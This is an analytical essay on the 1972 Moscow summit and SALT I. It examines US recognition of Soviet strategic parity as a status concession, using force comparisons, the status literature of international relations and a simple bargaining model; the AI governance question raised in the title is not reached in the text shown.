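# Recognition of Soviet Strategic Parity as a Status Concession, and Whether It Offers a Model for AI Governance with China

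## Strategic parity and the Moscow summit of 1972

In May 1972 Richard Nixon became the first American president to visit Moscow. During the nine-day visit he signed a series of agreements with Soviet leaders, led by Leonid Brezhnev, the head of the Communist Party. Two of the agreements limited nuclear weapons. These agreements and the talks that produced them, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of 1969 to 1972, are known as SALT I. Another document, the Basic Principles of Relations, set out in twelve points how the two countries would deal with each other. Soviet leaders read it as an American acknowledgement that their country was an equal superpower.

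A state can acknowledge a rival's strategic parity without giving up any missiles, so the acknowledgement is a useful offer if the rival wants it enough to concede something in return. But if the rival accepts it and carries on as before, making the offer was a mistake, and perhaps a serious one.

Political scientists use the word status for the rank other states acknowledge a state to have, as distinct from its material power. Recognition is an act or statement by which one state acknowledges the rank another claims. A negotiator who grants recognition in the hope of getting something in return makes a status concession. Strategic parity is a rough balance in long-range nuclear forces, such that neither side could expect to escape devastating retaliation. The Soviet Union reached parity by building missiles, but recognition had to come from other states.

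### The forces

Each country could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's territory in three ways. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) were launched from fixed sites on land, mostly underground silos. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) gives their range as about 3,000 to 8,000 nautical miles. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) were harder for an enemy to locate before launch because the submarines were difficult to find. Long-range bombers took hours to reach their targets, compared with minutes for missiles, but each bomber could carry several bombs.

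American planners kept all three as insurance. The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976) explained that if one failed, the other two could still retaliate, and that an attacker could not expect to catch all three at once. The United States therefore kept about half of its missile submarines at sea and many of its bombers on alert. Soviet commanders normally had no more than 15 percent of their missile submarines on patrol, apparently because they expected some warning before a war.

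Counting launchers (silos, submarine tubes and bombers) gives quite a different picture of these forces from counting the warheads and bombs they carry. For missiles, the two counts stayed close until 1970, when the United States began to deploy MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. The CIA assumed three warheads for the American Minuteman III and ten for the submarine-launched Poseidon. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs about five years after the United States.

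Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, compiled both counts year by year for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Four of their years show the change:

| End of year | Country | ICBMs | SLBMs | Bombers | All launchers | Warheads and bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | United States | 203 | 144 | 1,306 | 1,653 | 3,267 |
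| 1962 | Soviet Union | 30 | 72 | 133 | 235 | 481 |
| 1966 | United States | 1,004 | 560 | 575 | 2,139 | 4,607 |
| 1966 | Soviet Union | 333 | 78 | 159 | 570 | 954 |
| 1970 | United States | 1,054 | 656 | 390 | 2,100 | 4,960 |
| 1970 | Soviet Union | 1,361 | 317 | 157 | 1,835 | 2,216 |
| 1972 | United States | 1,054 | 656 | 457 | 2,167 | 7,601 |
| 1972 | Soviet Union | 1,547 | 503 | 157 | 2,207 | 2,573 |

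The Soviet figures are estimates, since Moscow published almost nothing about its forces, and the estimates for 1962 differ a good deal. *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, a tally drawn from Raymond Garthoff and Robert McNamara, lists 44 Soviet ICBMs rather than 30, and more than 6,000 American warheads against about 300. Nobody disputes that the American lead in warheads that year was enormous, but it could have been anywhere from seven to one to twenty to one.

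In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to withdraw the missiles he had sent to Cuba. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* (2013), a history by its former editor John Correll, Soviet leaders resolved never to suffer such a humiliation again and pushed hard to build up their forces. McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, held that the United States needed only enough surviving weapons to inflict intolerable damage in reply to an attack, which he defined in 1965 as destroying a quarter to a third of the enemy's population and about two-thirds of its industry. More launchers beyond that point added little, and the American missile force stopped growing in 1967. McNamara also saw no sign in 1965 that the Soviets meant to match it, but within five years they had more ICBMs than the United States.

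The date of parity depends on who was counting and what they counted. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXIV* says that rough parity already existed when Nixon took office in January 1969. The CIA's analysts put it in the mid-1970s. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw "relative strategic parity" at the signing of SALT I, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. On the figures of Norris and colleagues, the two sides had about the same number of launchers around 1972, but the United States still had almost three times as many warheads. By about 1970, the United States had become unable to protect its cities from Soviet retaliation through any plausible attack, and this change did not require the two arsenals to be strictly equal.

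Nixon had promised in the 1968 campaign to restore clear-cut superiority. A week after his inauguration he said that he preferred the word "sufficiency" to either superiority or parity, and he did not raise superiority as a goal again. In a February 1971 report, he told Congress that small numerical advantages now had "little military relevance". But in the section *The strategic balance*, he asked whether Moscow wanted only the ability to retaliate, in which case limits were possible, or a force that could destroy American missiles in their silos. He admitted that the past year had given no definitive answer.

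### The leaders and a private channel

As General Secretary of the party, Brezhnev dominated the leadership he shared with Alexei Kosygin, the premier, and Nikolai Podgorny, the formal head of state. Andrei Gromyko was his foreign minister and Anatoly Dobrynin his ambassador in Washington. Nixon relied on Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, far more than on William Rogers, the Secretary of State.

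Kissinger and Dobrynin conducted much of the business in private talks. *Historical Research Project No. 1454 United States-Soviet Summits 1972-1979* (1985), a secret study by State Department historians that the CIA has since released, reconstructs these talks. By the spring of 1970 Nixon was sending the most important questions through this channel and leaving the State Department out. Kissinger added arms control to it in January 1971. Official delegations kept negotiating in Helsinki and Vienna, with Gerard Smith leading the American one, but Kissinger and Dobrynin settled some of the same points without them. In early 1972 the two men discussed missile defences, submarines and the length of a missile freeze without the knowledge of Smith's delegation.

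Secrecy let Nixon bargain across issues. Under what he and Kissinger called linkage, progress on one issue, such as arms control or commerce, depended on Soviet behaviour on another, such as Berlin or Vietnam. Secrecy also had drawbacks. The channel's first notable result was an understanding in May 1971 that limits on defensive and offensive missiles would be agreed together, but Smith believed that his Soviet counterpart had offered as much the previous December.

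Rogers fared worse than Smith. When Brezhnev invited Nixon to Moscow in August 1971, nobody told Rogers, the Secretary of State. Two months later, Nixon and Kissinger pretended to him that Gromyko had just brought the invitation. At his first talk with Brezhnev in Moscow, Nixon admitted that Rogers still knew nothing of the Basic Principles, and Brezhnev arranged for the draft to surface in a way that would not embarrass Nixon. The State Department, which would ordinarily have weighed every word of such a declaration, therefore had almost no part in it.

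The State Department historians had no access to presidential records in 1985 and relied heavily on Kissinger's memoirs, so their account of what he intended comes partly from him.

### From Helsinki to Afghanistan

Détente, from the French for relaxation, is the usual name for the easing of US-Soviet tension from about 1969 to 1979. Kissinger described it as a way to "manage the emergence of Soviet power". The main dates are listed below.

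| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1969 | SALT opens in Helsinki |
| 20 May 1971 | The two governments announce that they will limit missile defences and offensive missiles together |
| July 1971 | Nixon reveals that Kissinger has been to Beijing in secret |
| 12 October 1971 | Washington and Moscow announce a summit for the following May |
| February 1972 | Nixon visits China |
| 20–24 April 1972 | Kissinger makes a secret visit to Moscow |
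| 8 May 1972 | Nixon announces the mining of Haiphong harbour in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally |
| 22–30 May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev meet in Moscow |
| June 1973 | Brezhnev visits the United States |
| June–July 1974 | Nixon returns to Moscow, weeks before he resigns |
| November 1974 | Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agree the outline of a second SALT treaty at Vladivostok |
| July–August 1975 | Ford and Brezhnev meet at Helsinki, where 35 states sign accords on European security |
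| June 1979 | Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter sign the SALT II treaty in Vienna |
| December 1979 | Soviet forces invade Afghanistan, and the Senate never ratifies SALT II |

The months before the summit already show some Soviet concern with rank. Kissinger visited Moscow in April partly because Soviet officials had pressed for a secret visit like the one Beijing had received. Brezhnev went ahead with the summit even after the United States mined Haiphong harbor, although Kissinger had thought that heavier bombing alone would lead him to cancel. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who helped prepare the summit and later defected, wrote that the leadership was by then too committed to consider canceling seriously. It is harder to say why they were so committed, because missile limits, trade and the American opening to China all gave them reasons to hold the summit, as would any wish for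 recognition.

### What the two governments signed

Negotiators had finished most of the texts before the summit. At their first full session, Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to sign something every day for the publicity.

- 23 May: an agreement on environmental protection set up joint research and consultations, and one on medical science and public health began with cancer, heart disease and environmental health.
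- 24 May: an agreement on space provided for American and Soviet spacecraft to dock in orbit, with a first attempt planned for 1975, and another on science and technology created a joint commission to choose common projects.
- 25 May: the agreement on incidents at sea gave the two navies rules for operating close to each other, and it proved the most durable of the lesser texts.
- 26 May: the ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles, on identical terms for both sides, so that neither could hope to shield itself from retaliation.
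- 26 May: the Interim Agreement froze land-based and submarine-based missile launchers for five years, at levels that gave the Soviet Union the larger number, and left bombers and MIRVs alone.
- 29 May: the Basic Principles committed both governments to restraint, to negotiation and to respect for each other's security "based on the principle of equality".
- 29 May: a joint communiqué recorded the results of the week and, on Vietnam, simply printed the two positions one after the other.

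The two sides did not sign a trade agreement at the summit. The American Presidency Project's *Joint Communique Following Discussions With Soviet Leaders* (1972) records only a decision to complete one soon and the creation of a joint commercial commission.

The first of the Basic Principles, which President Nixon signed, based relations between the two countries on "peaceful coexistence". This was a Soviet term, and its settled meaning in Soviet doctrine was that states with opposed social systems could avoid war with each other while their ideological struggle continued.

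The two sides ranked the documents differently. The State Department historians considered the arms agreements and the personal relationship between Nixon and Brezhnev the main achievements, though they noted how much the Basic Principles meant in Moscow. Georgy Arbatov, who advised the Soviet leadership on American affairs, began with the Basic Principles when he reviewed the same agreements for Soviet readers in *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*. His choice may well reflect official preferences, but the order of a list is weak evidence, and the joint communiqué uses the same order.

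On 2 June the Soviet and American ambassadors to the United Nations, Yakov Malik and George Bush, sent the text of the declaration to the Security Council and asked its president to circulate it. *Letter dated 2 June 1972 from the Permanent Representatives* (Malik and Bush, 1972) placed the declaration ahead of the communiqué and did not enclose the arms agreements. Recognition is more valuable when third parties can see it, and every member of the Council could see the declaration within four days of its signing.

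This exchange raises two questions. How much did recognition influence Soviet leaders, compared with the missile limits, trade and fear of China that also led them to negotiate? And can the exchange be repeated, for instance between the United States and China over rules for artificial intelligence?

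## How recognition can be exchanged for restraint

A government will accept limits on its weapons in return for recognition of its rank only if it values that recognition. Some political scientists treat rank as a means to other things. Governments tend to consult a state that they all regard as a great power before acting in its neighbourhood, include it when they draw up rules, and avoid provoking it over small matters. A state without that rank has to win each of these favours separately, with threats or payments. Other political scientists hold that nations want rank for its own sake. *Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko 2010) starts from social identity theory, a psychological theory that groups strive for a positive and distinctive identity. On this view, a nation that others treat as second-rate will try to change that even if it gains nothing material.

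The disagreement matters in practice because a government that wants rank as a means to other privileges will judge an acknowledgement by the privileges that follow, and will soon stop caring about the document if none do. A government that wants rank for its own sake may be content with the signing ceremony.

Leaders' statements seldom show which motive is at work, or whether status is the motive at all. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned his colleagues that if Russia failed to protect Serbia it would have to take second place among the powers. In *Fighting for Status* (2017), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon interprets this as mostly a concern with status. Jack Levy disagrees in his introduction to a set of reviews of the book (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*). He and a co-author think Sazonov feared for Russia's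 reputation for resolve and for the balance of power, and they point out that his report to the tsar the next day hardly mentioned status. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) reserve the word "reputation" for beliefs about a state's traits or likely behaviour, which distinguishes it from status. Politicians rarely separate the two so carefully, which also makes it hard to identify the motive behind Soviet statements about equality.

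### Who can confer rank, and at what cost

Status consists of beliefs, including beliefs about what others believe, so a state cannot give itself status. Barry O'Neill, one of the reviewers, remarks that it makes no sense to claim high status in a group where nobody realizes it.

Recognition from some states counts for more than recognition from others. If the United States, China, Russia, India and Brazil all treated France as outranking Britain, Renshon suggests, the rest of the world would eventually follow. Germany acted on this logic before the First World War when it provoked crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, though it had no interest in acquiring the country. Joslyn Barnhart, another of the reviewers, argues that its leaders wanted Britain and France to treat Germany as a world power and to make any concession publicly. *Challenges from Below* (2021) finds a similar emphasis in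 existing explanations of why rising powers grow dissatisfied: the established powers refuse to treat them as equals, or the rising powers compare themselves with the established ones and are troubled by the difference. By the same reasoning, Bulgaria could not change other states' views by calling the Soviet Union a superpower, but the United States could, because it already held that rank and had the most to lose by sharing it.

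That potential loss makes an acknowledgement believable. If calling a rival an equal carried no risk, a government that privately despised the rival would do it as readily as one that meant it, and the rival would learn nothing from it. An acknowledgement is harder to fake when it causes trouble with allies or voters, or requires the government to give up some freedom of action.

Steven Ward's *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* helps explain why a government might refuse to recognize another state's status. High rank carries rights that lower-ranked states do not have, so acknowledging a state's rank invites it to claim those rights. Ward argues that a government may refuse because it is anxious about its own position, because the rights conflict with its other interests, or because it fears for the ideas that support order at home and abroad. His case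 is the American refusal to accept Japan's claims to equal status in the decades before the Second World War.

Renshon thinks events change beliefs about rank when they are public, dramatic and unambiguous, and that this is why states fight for rank. A summit can be public and dramatic, but diplomatic language is usually ambiguous, and two governments can sign the same sentence about equality while expecting different things from it.

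### How two states can share the top rank

Trading rank for restraint is difficult if rank is relative, because one state can then rise only if another falls. The United States could raise the Soviet Union only by lowering itself, which no sensible government would offer in return for a modest limit on missiles.

The difficulty is smaller than it looks, because "status" has two senses. Renshon's *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) quotes a definition on which status can mean either membership of a defined club of states or rank within it. Rank is strictly competitive, but membership is less so, because a club can admit a second member without expelling the first. The first member gives up being the only member, and both then have an interest in keeping everyone else out. Røren argues in *International Security* that states rarely seek recognition from the whole world and instead seek it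 in "social clubs" of this kind, each with its own criteria for entry.

Status depends on the distances between states as well as their order. O'Neill objected that Renshon treated status as a bare ranking, which cannot show that the first state is slightly above the second and the second far above the third. Renshon largely conceded the point and illustrated it with the Cold War, when the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was much smaller than the gap between the Soviet Union and the next state. An American acknowledgement of Soviet equality thus moved the two countries only a little closer together, while it confirmed how far both stood above Britain, France and China. Much of the resulting loss of status fell on states that had no part in granting the recognition.

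Marina Duque's *Recognizing International Status* treats status as admission to a club whose rules the applicant must follow. From a study of the worldwide network of embassies, she argues that states recognize others similar to themselves, rather than those with the most impressive attributes, and that status reinforces itself once a state has it. By this argument, a communist state could not count on a large missile arsenal to gain admission.

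Even a club of two has a ranking, and William Wohlforth's work suggests that the ranking will cause conflict. *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* summarizes his argument that evenly balanced capabilities make the status hierarchy uncertain, and that conflict helps to resolve the uncertainty. When one state clearly leads in everything, a challenger has little to gain by disputing the ranking. When two are nearly level, each can cite some measure to claim that it is ahead. Parity therefore creates the ambiguity that recognition is supposed to remove. If both governments accept that they are equals, they have less to prove, but a small advantage would still put one of them first, and neither can be sure that the other has stopped wanting it.

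### How states try to rise, and what happens when they cannot

Paul, Larson and Wohlforth, in *Status in World Politics*, ask whether other states can accommodate the status ambitions of rising powers without violence. Part of the answer depends on how a power is trying to rise. Larson and Shevchenko distinguish three strategies, which a review from Air University Press defines briefly:

- **Social mobility** means copying the states of higher rank in the hope that they will accept the newcomer. One of the cases in Larson and Shevchenko's *Quest for Status* is Catherine the Great's attempt to westernize Russia.
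- **Social competition** means trying to equal or beat the leading states on their own ground. The German navy before 1914 fits this description, and so does the Soviet missile programme of the 1960s.
- **Social creativity** means finding another dimension on which to excel, or presenting a supposed weakness as a strength. Larson and Shevchenko have interpreted Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy in the late 1980s in this way.

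The usefulness of the last strategy depends on whether other states will accept achievement in a new area as a mark of status. Freedman (2025), in *Can Status Competition Save the World*, thinks they sometimes will, and that governments might come to compete over green energy much as they have over weapons.

*Prestige Matters*, an International Security policy brief based on Larson and Shevchenko's article, draws advice from this theory. It predicts that China and Russia will contribute more to global governance when they expect it to raise their prestige, and advises the West not to demand democratic reforms as part of the bargain. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school in international relations, proposed something similar half a century earlier and called such offers "status bribes".

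For arms control, the competitive strategy matters most. Some weapons seem to serve rank more than defence. O'Neill's example is a pair of Russian weapons that Vladimir Putin unveiled in 2018, a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Neither changed the strategic situation, since the United States already could not stop a Russian retaliation. *Status inconsistency in non democratic regimes and the import of major weapon systems* (Johnson and Shreve, 2023) treats war as a last resort for states whose achievements exceed the rank others give them, and looks at arms purchases instead. If a state builds missiles partly to earn recognition, a rival can remove one reason to build them by offering that recognition directly. But a leader who sees the missiles themselves as the proof of rank will not want to limit them unless the agreement is better proof.

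Refusing recognition can also be dangerous. *The Status of Status in World Politics* reviews four books, two of which stress this risk. Michelle Murray argues that the failure to recognize rising powers' claims is the main cause of the spirals of competition that accompany shifts in power. Ward, in *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers*, argues that some of these powers set out to overturn the existing order, instead of seeking a larger share within it, because their ambitions for status seem permanently blocked. When leaders and the public conclude that no achievement will ever earn them equal treatment, politicians who want to work within the rules lose the argument at home to those who want to break them.

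Ward himself has questioned whether social identity theory supports the inference that a rising power will cooperate if it is granted higher status. In the original psychology, mobility describes a person who leaves a low-ranked group for a higher one. A state cannot do this because it is itself the group. We therefore need evidence from cases to determine whether accommodation works.

In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Rohan Mukherjee gives the example of Japan, which accepted significant restraints on its forces, relative to Britain and the United States, at the Washington Naval Conference of the early 1920s. He attributes such choices to the way international institutions work. Citing psychological research, he notes that social groups cooperate more when members can rise in rank and when procedures are fair and transparent, and he expects rising powers to respond to international institutions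 in the same way. A state may then accept rules that put it at a disadvantage because following them marks it as a member in good standing. But Ward describes how the United States kept refusing Japan's claims to equality, so Japan's place at the Washington conference evidently did not settle the larger question of its rank.

### Renshon's evidence

Renshon's *Status Deficits and War* (2016) tests these ideas statistically, and his book extends the test. Because status exists only in people's beliefs, he estimated it from records, beginning in 1817, of which states sent diplomats to which others. Earlier researchers had counted the diplomats each state received, which treated an envoy from Togo as conferring as much status as one from the United States. Renshon weighted them with PageRank, the algorithm Google uses to rank web pages, so that a diplomat from a high-status state counts for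 more. Each state's score depends on the scores of the states that send it diplomats, so the algorithm calculates all the scores together.

He then ranked states by material capabilities, as a proxy for the status they would expect, and compared the two rankings. A hypothetical state ranked third in capabilities and seventh in status would have a deficit of four places. Since few countries compare themselves with the whole world, he used another algorithm to sort them into peer groups based on the pattern of their diplomatic ties, and calculated deficits within each group.

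States with status deficits were more likely to start wars and militarized disputes, which include threats and displays of force. Deficits measured within a state's peer group predicted this better than deficits measured across all states. Renshon also found that states that started a conflict had gained status both five and ten years later, and that winning added only moderately to the gain.

Some details make these results harder to apply to superpowers. Robert Trager, one of the reviewers, noted that status deficits had no effect on conflict before the First World War, the period in which historians have usually thought states cared most about status. Kathleen Powers noted that among major powers, a deficit within the peer group seemed to have no effect on starting disputes. Renshon agreed that the link is stronger for small states. The measure can also be wrong, as in 1817, when it ranked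 Bavaria first in the world and England fifth. Trager also raised the possibility that growing power causes the effects Renshon attributes to status. A state whose capabilities grow while its number of embassies stays the same has a larger deficit by definition.

*Status from fighting* (Ward 2020) challenged the finding that conflict raises status. Renshon's statistical models control for material power with a standard index, but Ward showed that the index is not linearly related to changes in diplomatic rank. Once he allowed for this, the apparent gain from starting a dispute disappeared and the gain from winning one shrank. His correction leaves open whether states with status deficits fight more, but it suggests that fighting is a poor way to close those deficits. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), a later book by Duque finds that developing nuclear weapons or adopting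 human-rights conventions rarely raises a state's status either. If states can do so little to raise their own rank, acknowledgement from a leading power should be worth more to them.

Renshon tested for a causal effect in an experiment reported in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*. Political and military leaders on a Harvard executive course, along with a matched group of Boston residents, played a game in which they could keep investing real money in a losing cause or walk away. Renshon first made some of them fear a loss of status. These subjects wasted more money overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those with little power wasted considerably more, while the powerful showed no significant change. The weak therefore responded to status more than the strong did, as in the diplomatic data. The evidence also concerns disputes and bad investments, so it does not show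 that a superpower will sign an arms agreement because someone has recognized its rank. Support for that claim has to come from the history of particular negotiations.

### Is prestige an illusion?

In *The Illusion of International Prestige*, Jonathan Mercer (2017) doubts that states can gain the prestige they seek. He argues that leaders do not study how much prestige their country has because they feel they already know. When they are proud of their country, they take their pride as evidence that others admire it. Foreign governments, however, have political and psychological reasons to explain the country's conduct in ways that give it no credit. Mercer supports this argument with evidence from the South African War of 1899 to 1902 and concludes that costly policies in pursuit of prestige are unjustified.

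One reply is that prestige differs from status. Prestige is admiration, and Mercer may be right that governments seldom feel it for one another. But governments can recognize another state's status through acts that require no admiration, such as accepting identical limits in a treaty or offering a seat at a conference. Brezhnev could obtain those from a president who disliked the Soviet system. Another possible reply, based on Røren's clubs, is that a state that fails to impress most of the world may still impress the few states whose opinion it cares about.

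Even if Mercer is right, the exchange could still work, because the state seeking recognition only has to believe that recognition is valuable, and that belief can be an illusion. But Mercer's account would make the exchange harder. Leaders who already feel sure of their country's prestige have little reason to make concessions to have a foreign government confirm it. A government that grants recognition but privately gives little weight to the other state's rank is also likely to show it sooner or later.

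### When recognition decides the matter

A simple inequality helps to separate the cases in which recognition matters from those in which it does not. Suppose a state is considering a limit on its forces. Let *w* be what it gains from the agreement in security and economic benefits, *v* the value it places on recognition, *p* the chance that the other side will honour the recognition in its later conduct, and *k* the military cost of the limit. The state accepts if

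*w* + *p*·*v* > *k*.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let *w* be 4, *v* 5 and *k* 6. Without recognition the state refuses, since 4 is less than 6. If it thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the other side will honour the recognition, the left side comes to 4 + 4 = 8 and it accepts. At 0.3 the left side is only 5.5 and it refuses. The balance tips at *p* = (*k* − *w*)/*v*, which here is 0.4. Changing *w* while holding *v* and *k* fixed brings out some further cases:

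| *w* | *p* | *w* + *p*·*v* | Without recognition | With recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 8 | Refuses | Accepts |
| 4 | 0.3 | 5.5 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 7 | 0.8 | 11 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 | Refuses | Refuses |

Recognition changes the state's decision only in the top row, where *w* is below *k* and *w* + *p*·*v* is above it. In the third row the state would have signed anyway, even if its leaders later speak warmly of equality. Anyone who credits recognition with the 1972 agreements must therefore show both that Soviet leaders cared about rank, which the historian Sergey Radchenko has documented at length, and that the other benefits fell short of the military cost.

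The restraint the grantor gains must also outweigh the disadvantages of granting recognition. These include objections from allies and voters, and any rights the other state goes on to claim as an equal. The grantor should count only restraint that it could not have had without granting recognition, so in the third row it gains nothing and still faces the disadvantages.

The two conditions are in tension, because recognition that involves little sacrifice is hard to believe. Suppose the restraint is worth 5 to the grantor. If the grantor loses 1 by making a vague declaration, and this leaves *p* at 0.3, the other state refuses the limit and the grantor is 1 worse off. If the grantor loses 3 by formally committing to equal treatment, and this raises *p* to 0.8, the other state accepts and the grantor has a net gain of 2. If the grantor would lose 6 by making the formal commitment, it would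 do better to offer nothing.

These quantities all change after the signing. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020), a comparison of Russia and China, argues that whether a state is rising or declining affects how useful it thinks more status would be and what risks it will take to get it. The value of *p* can change even faster, because each side watches how the other behaves. If the state in the example keeps accepting the military disadvantage year after year and comes to believe the chance of equal treatment is below 0.4, it no longer has a reason to keep to the limit.

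## What the SALT I numbers conceded

The ABM Treaty set the same limits for both countries, while the Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missiles. Those higher limits, which critics in Washington saw as the American concession, mostly covered missiles the Soviet Union had already built or was building. The equal limits in the ABM Treaty, by contrast, set what each country would be entitled to from then on.

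### Equal limits on missile defence

The ABM Treaty banned nationwide defences against ballistic missiles but let each side defend its capital and one field of ICBMs. Article III, as reproduced by CVCE, an archive of European history, allowed up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles within 150 kilometres of the capital, and set the same limits for the ICBM field. The State Department's analysis of the treaty put the total at 200 launchers and 200 interceptors for each country. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that left each side with one site. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States deactivated its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a group that follows nuclear policy.

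Neither country wanted both of the sites the treaty allowed it. Burr (2001) explains in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that the Soviets were building a defence of Moscow and had no interest in defending missile silos. The Americans were building a defence of silos, and Congress had little interest in paying for one around Washington. The negotiators gave each country the right to build both kinds of defence, when they could have allowed each only the one it was already building. The additional right had little military value, but it made the two countries' entitlements identical.

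The treaty also made a substantive concession: by giving up the defence of its cities, the United States accepted the mutual vulnerability on which parity rests. In May 1969 Kissinger had advised Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He suspected that the prospect of such retaliation would weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. Three years later Nixon signed the treaty, which protected that Soviet ability and had no expiry date.

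Nixon gave up less than this suggests, because Congress was already unlikely to approve the full missile defence. The administration planned 12 Safeguard sites, but in August 1969 the programme survived in the Senate only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to limit each side to a defence of its capital. Burr thinks that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them get more money for Safeguard, but the Soviet delegation took up the idea. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for the summit, conceded that full Safeguard could not get through Congress "under any circumstances". In return for giving it up, Nixon got a limit on a defence the Soviets might have built.

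### Unequal limits on missiles

The Interim Agreement that Brezhnev signed contains no figure for land-based missiles. Article I, reproduced in NTI's *SALT I*, forbids both countries to start building additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, and an agreed statement lets them finish those already under construction. The totals usually cited are 1,054 American launchers and 1,618 Soviet ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* describes the Soviet total as an estimate. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* treats both totals as ceilings, which they were in effect.

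A protocol did give figures for submarines. The United States could have up to 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Above a base of 656 American and 740 Soviet launchers, each new one had to replace an older launcher. To reach their ceilings, the Soviets would have to retire 210 old launchers and the Americans 54. If both retired ICBMs to make room, their totals would not change:

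- United States: 1,054 + 656 = 1,710, or 1,000 + 710 = 1,710.
- Soviet Union: 1,618 + 740 = 2,358, or 1,408 + 950 = 2,358.

The Soviet total was thus 38 percent larger. It was also well above the number of Soviet missiles that Norris and colleagues counted at the end of 1972, largely because the agreement included launchers still under construction.

The figure of 62 submarines, which looks like the most generous in the agreement, began as an American projection. According to the *Memorandum of Conversations* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Kissinger explained the arithmetic to Leonid Smirnov, who oversaw the Soviet arms industry. American officials had started with the 41 to 43 modern submarines they thought the Soviets had. They added boats to replace older submarines, which made 48, and then boats to replace the oldest Soviet ICBMs, which made 62. Brezhnev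 later handed Kissinger a paper with the same number. Kissinger rejected the Soviet reasoning about the 48 but told Smirnov that it made no difference how Moscow arrived at 62.

Whether the limit of 62 submarines restrained the Soviets depends on how many they would otherwise have built. The briefing notes estimated that the Soviets could have had 80 to 85 within five years by building eight or nine a year. In *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told his deputy, Alexander Haig, that the limit was about 25 below what the Soviets could have built. These estimates cover what the Soviets could build, not what they planned to build, and the officials who made them were preparing to defend the agreement. The same notes admitted that the Soviets might not have intended to add any more land-based missiles.

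### Who was ahead?

What the SALT I numbers conceded depended on which measure one used. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* records that Kissinger and James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, went through several measures in March 1973, including throw weight, the weight a missile can carry towards its target. In the table below, the figures for missile launchers come from the 1972 agreement and the American counts behind it, those for warheads from Norris and colleagues, and the rest from the 1973 meeting.

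| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Who is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 | Soviet Union |
| Submarine missile launchers, base | 656 | 740 | Soviet Union |
| Submarine missile launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 | Soviet Union |
| All missile launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 | Soviet Union |
| Heavy bombers | 550 | 140 | United States |
| Missile launchers and bombers | about 2,260 | about 2,500 | Soviet Union, narrowly |
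| Warheads and bombs, end of 1972 | 7,601 | 2,573 | United States |
| ICBM throw weight, as a ratio | 1 | 4 | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw weight plus bomber payload | – | – | Roughly equal |

The bomber figures are the least settled. Kissinger's figure of 550 American bombers included 110 in storage, and the 1972 briefing notes listed about 450 American B-52s against 190 Soviet heavy bombers. On either count the United States had more than twice as many. Kissinger also warned against relying on the last row of the table, because bombers were too slow for a surprise attack, while heavy missiles with accurate warheads might destroy American silos.

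The Interim Agreement limited only the launchers in the first four rows, and the Soviet Union led in all four. American officials could accept this because the agreement did not restrict their own programmes. According to the briefing notes, MIRVs would double the warheads on the Minuteman force, from about 1,100 to 2,100, without any new silos. Kissinger later told the National Security Council that the United States had agreed to Soviet advantages in quantity "in return for our qualitative advantage". Brezhnev seems to have understood the bargain similarly. In a later *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian, he reminded Kissinger that the Soviet Union had signed even though it was behind in multiple warheads.

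A fuller agreement would have forced one of the governments to sign something it could not easily defend. A limit on warheads at existing levels would have locked in the American lead. A combined limit on missiles and bombers would have given the two sides nearly equal totals, but Moscow would have insisted on counting American aircraft based near its borders. Because the agreement left out warheads and bombers, a Soviet official could point to the launchers and an American official to everything else, and each could call the balance fair without contradicting any figure in the agreement.

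Kissinger told Haig that a ban on MIRVs had been "unobtainable", but Washington had not tried very hard to get one. In March 1973 Kissinger recalled that four years earlier Nixon had rejected moves to limit the American programme, and called this a very wise decision. The two sides had also made incompatible proposals. The Americans wanted to limit testing and deployment, which they could observe from outside. The Soviets wanted to limit production and deployment but refused the on-site inspections needed to verify limits on production. The American test ban would have stopped the Soviets before they had a working MIRV, while the Soviet proposal would have let them keep testing until they caught up.

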